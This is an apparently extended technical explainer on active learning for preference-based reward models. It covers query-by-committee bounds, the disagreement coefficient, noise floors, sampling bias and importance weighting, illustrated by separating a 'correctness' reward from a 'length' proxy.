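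The guarantee requires committee members to be exact random draws from the surviving hypotheses, and ordinary training doesn't produce such draws. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, tested this on noiseless perceptrons with 2,000 weights and a pool of 20,000 examples. Committees trained by gradient descent from random starting points fell short of halving the surviving hypotheses with each label, and enlarging the committees barely helped. Cui and colleagues suspect that the members covered too little of the hypothesis set. A single logistic regression that queried the examples nearest its own boundary did better. A specialised algorithm that estimates the posterior directly gained almost a full bit per label, until the labels had supplied nearly all the information in the pool. Neural committees are harder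 still, because all their members can make the same mistake.

Finally, the guarantee requires a proof that the gain per query stays above g. In *Structural query-by-committee*, Dasgupta and Tosh (2018) report that such quantities have been hard to compute in all but a few simple cases. Neural reward models are not among those cases.

### Tolerating noise

Dasgupta and Tosh penalize hypotheses instead of eliminating them. After each answer, hypotheses that predicted it keep their weight, and the others have theirs multiplied by e^−β. An infinite β gives the original algorithm. They prove that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the probability of the true one converges to 1 if the right answer to every question is the most common answer by a margin of at least λ, and β is at most λ/2.

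The proof requires small updates. If people answer correctly 80% of the time, λ is 0.6 and β can be at most 0.3, so a contradicted hypothesis keeps 74% of its weight. Bayes' rule would leave it with 25%, relative to a hypothesis that predicted the answer. In Dasgupta and Tosh's simulations, query selection beat random labelling throughout. A large β worked well when noise was low, and a smaller one worked better when noise was high.

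The margin condition allows for careless annotators but not for annotators who share a bias. If most of them pick the long, wrong answer when length and correctness conflict, the hypothesis that satisfies the condition is "the longer answer is better", and the algorithm converges on that proxy.

Near-ties also violate the condition, and they can remove the exponential saving. If the person in the word-gap problem answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward difference changing by 1 for every 100 words, then ten words from the switching point they choose the response they favour only 52.5% of the time. Binary search quickly moves to such pairs. By the p(1 − p) measure of information, locating w with a standard error of 10 words takes about 400 labels at the switching point, compared with about 1,000 for random pairs if w is near the middle of the range. Halving the standard error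 quadruples both numbers, so selection reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 2.5 at any precision.

Zhu describes a classical lower bound that supports the same conclusion: when noise is high, active learning cannot improve on random labelling, and exponential savings usually require simple hypotheses and favourable noise. This problem does not arise when choosing between "correct" and "long", as long as the two make clearly different predictions on conflicting pairs, but it does arise when measuring exactly how much length a person will trade for correctness.

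For models that output a continuous score, Dasgupta and Tosh offer a second version that penalises each hypothesis by its logistic loss, the usual training loss for Bradley-Terry models. It picks queries with probability proportional to the variance of the reward difference. It also allows near-ties, and still converges if the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's answers exactly, an assumption they call "a useful but idealized mathematical abstraction". But the permitted β is only about 0.002 for reward differences of up to 3, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating corresponds to β = 1.

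### Answers with more structure

The "structural" part of the method lets the learner ask about larger objects. In one of Dasgupta and Tosh's examples, the learner proposes sorting five animals into {zebra, giraffe, dolphin} and {whale, seal}, and the person corrects one fault by saying that dolphin and whale belong together. A learner could similarly propose a ranking of ten chatbot responses, and the person would confirm or reverse one of its 45 pairwise comparisons.

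Plain query by committee would work badly here because two members will nearly always disagree somewhere in a ranking of ten items. Structural query by committee instead makes a query with probability equal to the share of pairwise comparisons on which the two members differ. If they differ on 2 of the 45 comparisons among ten items, it makes a query about 4% of the time.

The savings in practice were smaller than the noiseless theory suggests. In handwritten digit recognition, an ordinary labelling task, 1,250 selected labels gave the same error as 2,500 random ones.

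### A finite list of reward hypotheses

The guarantee is clearest when the learner starts from a list of k reward hypotheses. Suppose there are four, which reward correctness, length, confidence and flattery. Two noiseless labels are enough to identify the right one. In the first query, response A is more correct and longer, while response B is more confident and more flattering. If the person picks A, the learner rules out confidence and flattery. The second query compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the person's choice shows whether the reward is for correctness or length.

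If every query splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, q queries reduce k hypotheses to k/2^q, so log₂ k queries leave one. For example, ten queries are enough for 1,024 hypotheses. No method can guarantee a single remaining hypothesis with fewer than log₂ k queries, because q yes-or-no answers form only 2^q patterns and each hypothesis must produce a different pattern.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives conditions under which near-even splits of the hypotheses exist. In a preference query where response A leads response B on every feature, every hypothesis predicts that A is preferred. Changing the pair one feature at a time until B leads on all of them reverses every prediction. If each step reverses only one hypothesis's prediction, some pair along the way must split the remaining hypotheses evenly, or within one if their number is odd. If a step can reverse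 up to four predictions, Nowak's theorem still guarantees that 39 queries will identify the correct hypothesis among 1,024. However, a pool of natural responses may not contain the intermediate pairs.

Noisy answers increase the number of labels needed, but that number still grows logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. At 80% accuracy, asking each of the ten queries 15 times and taking the majority answer gives a 96% chance of getting all ten right and uses 150 labels. Reweighting the hypotheses after every answer takes fewer. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the entropy from uncertainty sampling. At 80% accuracy this is 0.278 bits, so obtaining ten bits takes at least about 36 labels. At the lawyers' 66.9% accuracy, it takes at least about 119. Naghshvar and colleagues give a selection rule that approaches this kind of limit when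 the available queries can split the hypotheses in enough different ways.

The number of labels needed no longer grows logarithmically with the number of hypotheses when the hypotheses differ only in rare cases. If each of the 1,024 hypotheses departs from a common pattern on a single, different pair, a query about that pair either confirms its hypothesis or eliminates only that one. Finding the right hypothesis can then take 1,023 labels, even if every label is correct.

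## What does the disagreement coefficient say about the number of labels?

Ten noiseless labels can pick out one of 1,024 reward hypotheses if each query splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, but it can take over a thousand labels if the hypotheses differ only in rare cases. The *disagreement coefficient* helps place a problem between these extremes. It measures how many pairs the surviving hypotheses still disagree on once they are all close to the truth.

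### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

The simplest algorithm that the coefficient describes is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who introduced it in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). It works like query by committee, but instead of checking only two randomly drawn hypotheses, it requests a label for a randomly drawn pair whenever any two hypotheses in the version space disagree on it. If all of them predict the same preference, CAL skips the pair because the answer is already known.

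The learner asks about the pairs on which at least two surviving hypotheses differ, and these pairs form the *region of disagreement*. Cohn and colleagues point out that the size of this region also limits the error of whichever surviving hypothesis the learner uses. With noiseless labels, the true hypothesis always survives, so any other survivor can be wrong only on pairs in the region.

Query by committee usually skips a pair on which only a few survivors disagree with the rest, but CAL queries it as readily as one that splits the survivors in half. This makes CAL somewhat less efficient. On the word-gap problem, where the learner looks for the length at which a person starts to prefer a wrong answer, a CAL label yields 0.72 bits on average, compared with 0.84 for a two-member committee and 1 for binary search. CAL needs about 10 labels to reach an error of 1% and about 15 to reach 0.1%,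 still far fewer than random labelling needs.

### The coefficient and the bound

CAL saves labels only if the region of disagreement shrinks as the hypotheses become more accurate. If each hypothesis errs in a different rare case, the region can stay large no matter how accurate the hypotheses are.

Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, measures this as follows. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of pairs. The disagreement coefficient is

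θ = sup over r > ε of P(a random pair lies in the region of disagreement of B(r)) / r,

where ε is the target error and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. In the word-gap problem, the hypotheses within r = 1% of the truth put the switching point up to 10 words too high or too low. Together they dispute a band 20 words wide, which holds 2% of pairs. The ratio is 2 for every small r, so θ = 2.

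With noiseless labels, CAL needs on the order of θ d log(1/ε) labels, up to further logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Random labelling needs on the order of d/ε. The CAL bound comes from adding up the chance that each new pair needs a label. After m pairs, CAL has all m labels, either requested or inferred, so its survivors are as accurate as if a person had labelled every pair, with an error of about d/m. By the definition of θ, the region of disagreement then covers at most about θd/m of the pairs, which bounds the chance that the next pair needs a label. Over M pairs, these chances add up to about θ d ln M, and an error of ε takes about d/ε pairs. In the word-gap problem, CAL requests about 13 labels in the first thousand pairs and 27 in the first million.

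Hanneke also proved that no general bound for this algorithm can depend on θ much more favourably than this one.

### Two correlated features

A linear reward model with weights w predicts that a person will prefer A to B when w·Δφ > 0, where Δφ is again the vector of feature differences between the two responses. Each pair is therefore a single point, Δφ, and the model predicts the preference from which side of a plane through the origin the point is on.

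With two features, correctness and length, the dividing plane is a line. Suppose the differences in correctness and length within a pair follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. The hypothesis "correct" predicts from the sign of the first difference and "long" from the sign of the second. The two hypotheses disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. To see why, suppose the elongated cloud of points is stretched until it is round. The hypotheses' dividing lines then cross at an angle of arccos(ρ), and the pairs they disagree on are the points in the two wedges between the lines. At a correlation of 0.95, the wedges hold about 10% of pairs.

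In the round cloud, reward models within distance r of the true one have lines rotated by at most πr in either direction. These lines sweep out wedges containing a fraction 2r of the points, so θ is again 2. Stretching the cloud changes the pairs' coordinates and the models' weights, but not any model's prediction on any pair. Since θ depends only on how often predictions differ, no invertible linear map changes it, and θ is 2 whatever the correlation.

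Correlation still makes the problem harder, because the learner has to be more accurate. If "correct" and "long" conflict on 1.4% of pairs, a learner that accepts a 2% error may learn "long" instead of "correct". The table gives the average number of noiseless labels needed to rule out "long" when the person rewards only correctness and the learner starts with every possible pair of weights. If a share p of pairs conflict, random labelling takes 1/p labels and CAL takes 2 ln(1/p) + p.

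| Correlation | Conflicting pairs | Random labels | CAL labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 70 | 8.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.45% | 222 | 10.8 |

From the first row to the last, the number of labels grows by a factor of more than 22 for the random learner but only 2.3 for CAL. To separate a closely correlated proxy from the intended reward, a random learner needs labels in proportion to 1/ε, while an active learner needs them only in proportion to log(1/ε).

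### More features

θ grows slowly with the number of features. In high dimensions, most points on a sphere lie near any given plane through its centre, so tilting the plane slightly in every direction puts many of them in dispute. For pairs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is close to √(2πd) when d is large, which is about 25 for 100 features and 79 for 1,000.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) is mainly about reweighting selected labels to correct for the selection, but it also extends the disagreement coefficient from right-or-wrong errors to other losses. It proves that on the sphere the coefficient is at most (2C₁/C₀)√d, where C₁ and C₀ are the steepest and shallowest slopes of the loss. If reward differences go up to 3, the logistic loss of a Bradley-Terry model has a slope ratio of e³, or about 20, so the bound is about 40√d.

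Linear maps leave θ unchanged, so θ also grows as √d when the feature differences are Gaussian and correlated, as long as no correlation is perfect. Under those assumptions, a reward model with many correlated proxies has the same θ as one with independent features.

### Rare exceptions

Other kinds of hypothesis are much worse for CAL. Hanneke works out the case of an interval, which in the word-gap setting describes a person who prefers the longer, wrong answer only when it is between a and b words longer. If this window covers 50 of the 1,000 possible gaps, θ is 20. Until a pair falls inside the window, a narrow window anywhere else is still possible, so CAL has to ask about every pair it draws. Finding a pair inside the window takes about 20 labels, and CAL can then close in on the two edges quickly. If the person never prefers the wrong answer, the window has zero width and θ = 1/ε,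 its largest possible value, so CAL asks about every pair and saves no labels.

Linear reward models can have the same problem once they have three features. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 equally common pairs in which response A always leads by one unit on correctness, while the differences in length and confidence are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. A reward for correctness alone prefers A every time. For each pair, a rival linear reward model reverses that preference but agrees on the other 999, because it penalises that pair's particular mix of length and confidence very slightly more than it rewards correctness. Each rival is 99.9% accurate, but together the rivals disagree with the correctness reward on every pair, so θ is 1,000. Only a label on the pair that a rival reverses can rule it out, so a learner that must exclude every rival needs all 1,000 labels.

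Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, call the size of the largest such arrangement the *star number*. It is 2 for a single threshold and for linear rewards with two features, but infinite for intervals and for linear rewards with three or more features. They proved that the star number equals the disagreement coefficient under the least favourable distribution of pairs. If the star number s is finite, the best algorithm for noiseless learning needs at most on the order of s log(1/ε) labels in the worst case. If it is infinite, every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, the same growth as random labelling.

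Whether selection helps a linear reward model therefore depends on how the pairs are distributed. The disagreement coefficient is √d for a Gaussian cloud and 1/ε for the circle. Real preference data could have some of the circle's structure, because every rare topic has hypotheses such as "correct answers win, except on tax questions, where long answers win".

Much of the labeling in these cases goes toward checking a hypothesis. A learner may guess correctly at once that "this person never prefers the wrong answer", but confirming the guess requires checking everywhere a window could be. Hanneke separates the labels needed to find a good hypothesis from those needed to verify it, and shows that finding one is much easier. If the algorithm doesn't have to verify its result, for any class of finite VC dimension and any passive method, some active method eventually does better on every nontrivial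 target. This result is less reassuring for someone looking for a proxy, because they usually want evidence that the proxy is gone.

### The noise floor

With real labels, even the best hypothesis mispredicts some answers. Let ν be its error, and let ε now be the extra error that the learner may add. Hanneke, in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, derived the first general bound for this setting. It applies to A², a noise-tolerant relative of CAL. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, give the standard later form as

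θ (d log(1/ε) + d ν²/ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, compared with at least dν/ε² for random labelling. When ε is small, the ν²/ε² term dominates and the exponential saving disappears. What remains is a saving of at most about 1/(θν).

The floor exists because noise can be concentrated on the pairs where the hypotheses conflict. Suppose "correct" and "long" conflict on 20% of pairs, and on those pairs people choose the correct answer only 52.5% of the time. "Correct" then has an error rate of 9.5% and "long" an error rate of 10.5%. To find out which is better with 95% confidence, a learner needs about 1,080 labels even if it queries only conflicting pairs, and about 5,400 if it queries pairs at random. Selection still reduces the number of labels by a factor of five, but halving the gap between the two error rates quadruples both label counts.

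The earlier arithmetic, in which selection kept its twentyfold advantage even at the lawyers' accuracy, assumed that conflicting pairs are no noisier than the rest. Theorists call this *bounded noise*, meaning that each answer is wrong with probability at most β < 0.5. Hanneke and Yang show that bounded noise multiplies the number of labels by about 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 8.8 at 33.1%. The number of labels still grows logarithmically in 1/ε if the star number is finite. The algorithm in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) likewise needs on the order of θ log n labels for n examples under bounded noise, but may have to query nearly all n without such an assumption.

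For length, the less favourable case may be the realistic one. In *JudgmentBench*, the estimated effect of length was large enough to leave lawyers almost evenly split between a longer, weaker document and a shorter, better one. If labelers are split this way, the pairs where length and quality conflict also have the noisiest labels.

Theorists have disagreed about how much selection can help when nothing is known about the noise. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) repeats the usual view that active learning cannot, in general, do significantly better than random labelling in this setting. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) gives an algorithm whose bound has no θ in its leading term, so that term shrinks by a factor proportional to ν for every class of hypotheses. The two positions are closer than they sound, because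 if the best hypothesis errs on a third of answers, the saving of 1/ν is a factor of about three, which is useful but far from exponential. The bound's remaining terms can also be large for hypotheses with rare exceptions.

One way to avoid the lower bound on the number of labels is to let the model abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes an algorithm that recovers the exponential saving in labels when it may abstain on inputs whose labels are nearly random. Abstention suits preferences because two responses are often about equally good.

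### What the agreed pairs can still reveal

Skipping pairs outside the region of disagreement is safe when the goal is to find the hypothesis with the lowest average error. The remaining hypotheses all make the same mistakes on those pairs, so the mistakes cancel when the hypotheses are compared. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that skipping these pairs fails when the goal is to do well on the worst of several groups.

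Their example, applied to preferences, compares two reward models on coding and medical questions. The models disagree on half the pairs in each group. On the disputed pairs, the first model errs on 25% of coding questions and 33% of medical ones, while the second errs on 34% and 0%. The first therefore looks slightly better by worst-group error, at 33% against 34%. But if both models also err on half of the undisputed medical pairs and none of the undisputed coding pairs, the worst-group error over all pairs is 42% for the first model and 25% for the second, both on medical questions. A learner that labels only disputed pairs will choose the first model, even though the second has the lower worst-group error overall.

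Their algorithm therefore also labels a sample of undisputed pairs from every group, which adds a cost on the order of 1/ε² per group.

### Bounds for preference learning

CAL's region of disagreement doesn't directly apply to Bradley-Terry models, which predict probabilities. Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025) note in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* that it isn't clear how to define the region for such hypotheses. Two reward models that predict 0.80 and 0.81 for the same comparison differ, but hardly enough to justify a query. The paper's method scores each query by how far the hypotheses' predictions are from the average prediction, and reduces the weight of hypotheses that fit the answers badly. Active logistic regression has the same form as learning a linear reward from Bradley-Terry comparisons.

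They prove that the number of labels is at most a polynomial in the number the best possible algorithm would need, times d² and some logarithmic factors. The guarantee is loose, since the final error can be 17 times the target and the method succeeds with probability 0.7. But it applies to every distribution of inputs and doesn't use the disagreement coefficient.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a learner sometimes has to ask the same question twice. Suppose it gives 49.5% probability to each of two hypotheses that predict opposite answers with certainty, and 1% to the truth, which is that people split evenly. The first answer rules out one of the two hypotheses and leaves the truth at exactly 1%. A second answer that contradicts the first rules out the other. For "correct" and "long", asking two people about the same conflicting pair can therefore show that neither account is right.

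Selecting queries can still reduce the number of labels exponentially under Bradley-Terry noise. In one of their examples, inputs lie on a line of N steps, and near-ties occur only within a few steps of the switching point. An active learner needs on the order of log N log log N labels, while one that queries at random needs on the order of N. In the word-gap example, near-ties covered a large part of the range, and selection reduced the number of labels only by a factor of 2.5.

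Other bounds apply when the learner must also act, choosing a response to each prompt and deciding whether to ask a person to compare two candidates. Its *regret* is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best available ones. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari et al., 2023) studies a learner that asks only while its plausible reward models leave more than one candidate for the best response. Over T prompts, its regret is at most on the order of min(√T, d/Δ) and its number of queries at most on the order of min(T, d²/Δ²). Here d is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of questions where a model that fits all the earlier answers can still mispredict the next one. Δ is the smallest margin by which the best response beats any other on any prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with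 Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) gives bounds of order d²/Δ on regret and d²/Δ² on queries, where d is instead the number of features.

These bounds on the number of queries eventually stop growing with T. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, 10,000 queries are enough for a million prompts or a billion. But Δ is a minimum over all prompts, so one near-tie can make the bound too large to be useful. At Δ = 0.01 the bound rises to a million queries, which is no better than querying on every one of a million prompts.

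### Deep networks

None of these bounds gives a useful estimate for a large neural reward model. Suppose a developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer on 4,096 features, which is the case that best suits the theory. Even if the feature differences are Gaussian, θ is about 160. For an error of 1%, θ d ln(1/ε) is about 3 million labels, while d/ε for random labelling is about 410,000. The first figure is an upper bound without its constants, so it doesn't show that selection would do worse, but it gives no reason to expect selection to help.

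The problem is worse when the whole network is trained, because a network large enough to memorise its labels can fit all of them and still predict either answer on almost any new pair. Almost every new pair then lies in the region of disagreement, so CAL is little different from random labelling. The theory counts every set of weights that fits the labels, whereas training tends to find only some of them. Theorists don't have a version of θ that accounts for this tendency and that a developer could compute for a real reward model.

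In practice, learners use a rough approximation of the full region. Cohn and colleagues considered the simplest one, which trains a single network and treats inputs with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. This measures one network's uncertainty rather than the differences among all the networks that fit the labels, so it usually finds only a small part of the region. In one of their tests, the target consisted of two separate areas, and the initial random sample contained no positive examples from the second. The network's outputs there fell outside the uncertain range, and it still missed that area after ten rounds of querying.

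## How can choosing the labels mislead the learner?

The network that Cohn and colleagues tested missed the second area because its predictions there were wrong but high-confidence, so it didn't query that area. Any learner that selects its own queries runs this risk, because its labels are no longer a fair sample of the pool. *Sampling bias* is the mismatch between the pairs chosen for labelling and the pairs the model will be used on.

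### A small group that never gets a query

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with data on a line. The points fall into four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data, from left to right. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. The learner has to choose a threshold and label everything to the right of it positive.

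The best threshold lies between the first two groups. It misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, an error of 2.5%. But a learner that starts with a few random labels will probably see only the two large groups. Its first threshold then falls in the third group, near the centre of the line, and it queries the points closest to that threshold. The labels move the threshold to the point where the third group turns positive. This puts the whole second group on the wrong side, so the error is 5%. Further labels don't help, because every query goes to the third group. Dasgupta (2011) adds in *Two faces of active learning* that high dimensions have more places where such a group can go unnoticed.

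Starting with more random labels lowers the risk, but slowly. Ten random labels miss the second group 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of including it.

The same problem can arise with correctness and length. Suppose that in 90% of pairs, one response is both correct and much longer, and people prefer it. Another 5% are conflicting pairs, where people prefer a short correct response to a long wrong one. The last 5% are close pairs, where both responses are correct and people prefer the one that is a few words longer. A reward for length is wrong only on the conflicting pairs, so its error rate is 5%. A reward for correctness has to guess on the close pairs and gets half of them wrong, so its error rate is 2.5%.

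The first few random labels will probably come from the 90% of pairs on which length and correctness agree. If the learner settles on length and then queries the pairs it finds hardest to predict, it will choose pairs that are close in length, and every label will support length. It won't query the pairs on which length and correctness conflict, because they differ greatly in length and it predicts them confidently. A committee would flag those pairs only if at least one member rewarded correctness.

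A few labels on conflicting pairs may not correct the mistake. Suppose the learner has 10 labels on conflicting pairs and 200 on close pairs. Predicting by length gets the 10 conflicting pairs wrong, while predicting by correctness gets about 100 of the close pairs wrong, so training favours length. In a random sample with 10 labels of each kind, length would get 10 wrong and correctness about 5, so training would favour correctness.

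Sampling bias isn't always harmful. When Dasgupta and Hsu tested querying the points nearest the boundary on handwritten digits and newsgroup posts, it beat labelling random points. On the digits, the resulting model even seemed to have a lower error than one trained on all the labels, which they attributed to a lucky bias.

### Weighting the labels

One remedy is to let chance decide which pairs get a label and then correct for the odds. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the learner sees pairs one at a time and requests a label for pair t with probability pₜ. If it gets the label, it counts it 1/pₜ times. After T pairs, the estimated loss of a hypothesis h is

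L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where Qₜ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 if it didn't, and ℓ is the loss on that pair. The factor Qₜ/pₜ equals 1/pₜ with probability pₜ and 0 otherwise, so its average is pₜ × 1/pₜ = 1. On average, each pair therefore contributes exactly its own loss, as if a person had labelled every pair. This holds however the learner sets pₜ from earlier answers, provided that pₜ is never zero.

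Suppose the learner in the example sees 2,000 pairs, always asks about close pairs, and asks about each of the others with probability 0.1. It collects about 290 labels, of which 100 are on close pairs and 10 on conflicting ones. Each conflicting label counts ten times, so the error count is 100 for length and about 50 for correctness. These are 5% and 2.5% of the 2,000 pairs, which are the correct error rates.

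This increases variance, since the result now depends on ten labels. In about 6% of runs, the learner would get five or fewer labels on conflicting pairs, and length would look at least as good as correctness. The worst-case guarantee is also weak. If pₜ never falls below 0.1, the learner may need up to 200 times as many labels as random labelling would.

The method does much better than that in practice. One version trained ten decision trees on an initial sample and raised pₜ where their losses differed, keeping it at 0.1 or above. On five standard datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Compared with training on all the labels, its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher.

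These weights suit a stream of pairs. With a fixed pool, the learner draws pairs without putting them back, which changes the odds at every step. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a weight for that case. If the pool has N pairs, the learner will label M of them, and it picked the m-th with probability q, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

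If pairs are chosen uniformly at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 pairs and 100 labels to collect, if the first pair was ten times more likely to be chosen than it would be at random, its weight is about 0.19.

A learner that always picks the top-scoring pair can't use this correction, because no weight can make up for pairs that had no chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or sometimes picking a pair at random.

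They also found that removing the bias doesn't always help. The weights improved linear regression, but neural networks trained with them on images of digits and clothing did about the same or slightly worse. This happens because two biases partly cancel. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training error look too low. Selected examples are harder than average, which makes the error look too high. The weights remove only the second bias. They are still useful for estimating a finished model's error from selected labels, since the model is no longer being fitted.

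Developers of neural reward models can therefore reasonably skip the weights during training, but coverage still matters. The experiments measured average error, and the main ones used a randomised selection rule that could pick any image. Biases that cancel out won't help a reward model that makes confident but wrong predictions about a group it never queries.

### Asking more widely

Querying the whole region of disagreement, as CAL does, also avoids the trap. Dasgupta explains that this learner keeps every threshold between the two large groups as a candidate, so the candidates disagree about the small second group until a label resolves the disagreement. Similarly, "correct" and "long" both remain candidates after the early labels, and the learner queries the pairs on which they conflict.

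Wide querying takes more labels. When answers are noisy, the learner can drop a hypothesis only if its error exceeds the best one's by a safe margin. The statistical bounds that set this margin are usually loose, so too many hypotheses survive and the learner asks too many questions. Dasgupta ran a simulation with ten features in which the margin was as small as it could be without losing the best hypothesis, which no real learner could know. In that simulation, 50 selected queries brought the error as low as about 500 random ones did. But selection gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%, when the lowest possible error was 5%.

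Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to sample by cluster:

1. Before asking anything, the learner arranges the pool in a tree of clusters, from one that holds everything down to single examples.
2. It picks a cluster, and a person labels a random member of it.
3. If the labels in a cluster are mixed, the learner splits it. If they are nearly all the same, the learner samples it less often but doesn't abandon it.

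The learner labels points drawn at random from each cluster, so it can estimate how many mistakes it would make by giving the whole cluster the same label. This works well for finding rare groups. In a dataset of 43,500 space shuttle records with seven classes, the rarest class made up 0.014%, or about six records. Random sampling needed over 8,000 queries to find an example of every class, while cluster sampling needed 880.

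The clusters have to line up with the labels, though. Raw word counts gave poor clusters for newsgroup posts, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to try other ways of representing the text. They also describe a case, much like the length proxy, in which the method does worse than choosing what to label at random. Suppose half the pool is a cluster of response pairs that differ greatly in length, and the longer response wins in 95% of them. In the rest, a short correct answer wins. The other half is a cluster in which people split evenly, however finely the learner divides it. The learner samples the evenly split cluster ten times as often, although its predictions can improve only in the first cluster.

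Dasgupta and Hsu prove a limit on the damage in such cases. Either the learner samples the clusters that can improve at least half as often as random labelling would, or its error is already no more than about twice that of the best clustering. A learner can stay within this limit and still follow a proxy. In the example, the lowest possible error is 25%, all of it from the evenly split cluster. A learner that always predicts the longer response in the first cluster has an error of 27.5%, well within the limit, but gets every short correct answer wrong.

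The simplest remedy is to spend a fixed share of the queries on random pairs. If that share is 10% and conflicting pairs make up 5% of the pool, the 100 random pairs in 1,000 queries will include about five conflicting ones. Five surprising labels can be enough if they make the learner unsure about similar pairs, because its acquisition rule will then select more of those pairs. They will have little effect if the learner adds them, unweighted, to 900 labels on close pairs.

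### Questions that people cannot answer

Selected queries can also mislead the learner when people answer them badly. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal, which scores only the average prediction, splits the range in half by selecting a query about whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would be very informative if the person could tell the two speeds apart.

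Suppose the person prefers 8 metres per second, and the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from that. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. A choice between 2 and 8 tests the same thing, whether the preferred speed is above or below 5, and they would answer it correctly 99.8% of the time. Information gain is higher for the second question because it subtracts the noise expected in the answer.

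Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain and volume removal with simulated users on four control tasks. Depending on the task, the users averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run under information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Random queries produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of the difference comes from volume removal's tendency to choose hard questions.

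Letting people answer "about equal" cut the wrong answers further, to between 1.1 and 1.7 under information gain. The model for this option adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r(B) − r(A))).

With δ = 1 and two equally good options, the person picks each one 27% of the time and says "about equal" the other 46%.

The study also recruited 15 people for simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05). These results show that information gain is better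 than volume removal, but they don't show whether it is better than random choice, because the participants did not answer any randomly chosen questions.

The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop. If each question carries a penalty, such as one for the person's time, the learner should stop once no question offers more information than its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a learner that chooses questions by information gain.

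The rule estimates how hard a question is only from its model of the person, a limitation that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. For a conflicting pair, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one, a reward model may predict a confident choice because the two rewards differ widely. But an annotator who can't check the facts may guess, or may pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The rule would score this question as easy, and the labels would support the proxy.

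### Pairs that the model cannot learn

Some questions are easy for people to answer but waste labels because the model can't learn from the answers. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tested eight selection methods, including BALD, with five models and four datasets. None reliably beat random choice, and some did worse. Varying the initial random sample from 5% to 50% of the pool didn't change the result.

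To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the right answer to each question as training went on. For 25% to 30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout. Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. Many of these questions required reading text in the picture or using outside knowledge, which the models of the time couldn't do. The selection methods picked these examples first and moved on to learnable ones only as these ran out.

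In theory, BALD should ignore questions that labels can't resolve, but it can subtract only the noise that its committee members predict. Here the members kept disagreeing because they couldn't learn the pattern, even though the answers were consistent. A reward model that can't follow proofs would have the same trouble with pairs where the better response is the one with a valid proof.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, selection needed one-third to one-half as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This helped diagnose the problem but couldn't save labels in practice, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool.

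This kind of filtering could also be harmful when the aim is to expose a proxy. A reward model that has learned to reward length will consistently give a low probability to a human's choice of a short correct answer over a long wrong one. Such a pair looks like an outlier by the measure that Karamcheti and colleagues used, so the filter could remove the labels that contradict the proxy.

### Disagreement among people

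Committee disagreement measures how much the models differ, not how much the annotators do. Suppose half the annotators always choose the correct response on conflicting pairs and the other half always choose the long one. Early on, committee members disagree about these pairs because each has been trained on only a few labels. After enough labels, they all predict a 0.5 probability for each response. Disagreement is then zero and the learner stops querying these pairs, although the annotators are as divided as before.

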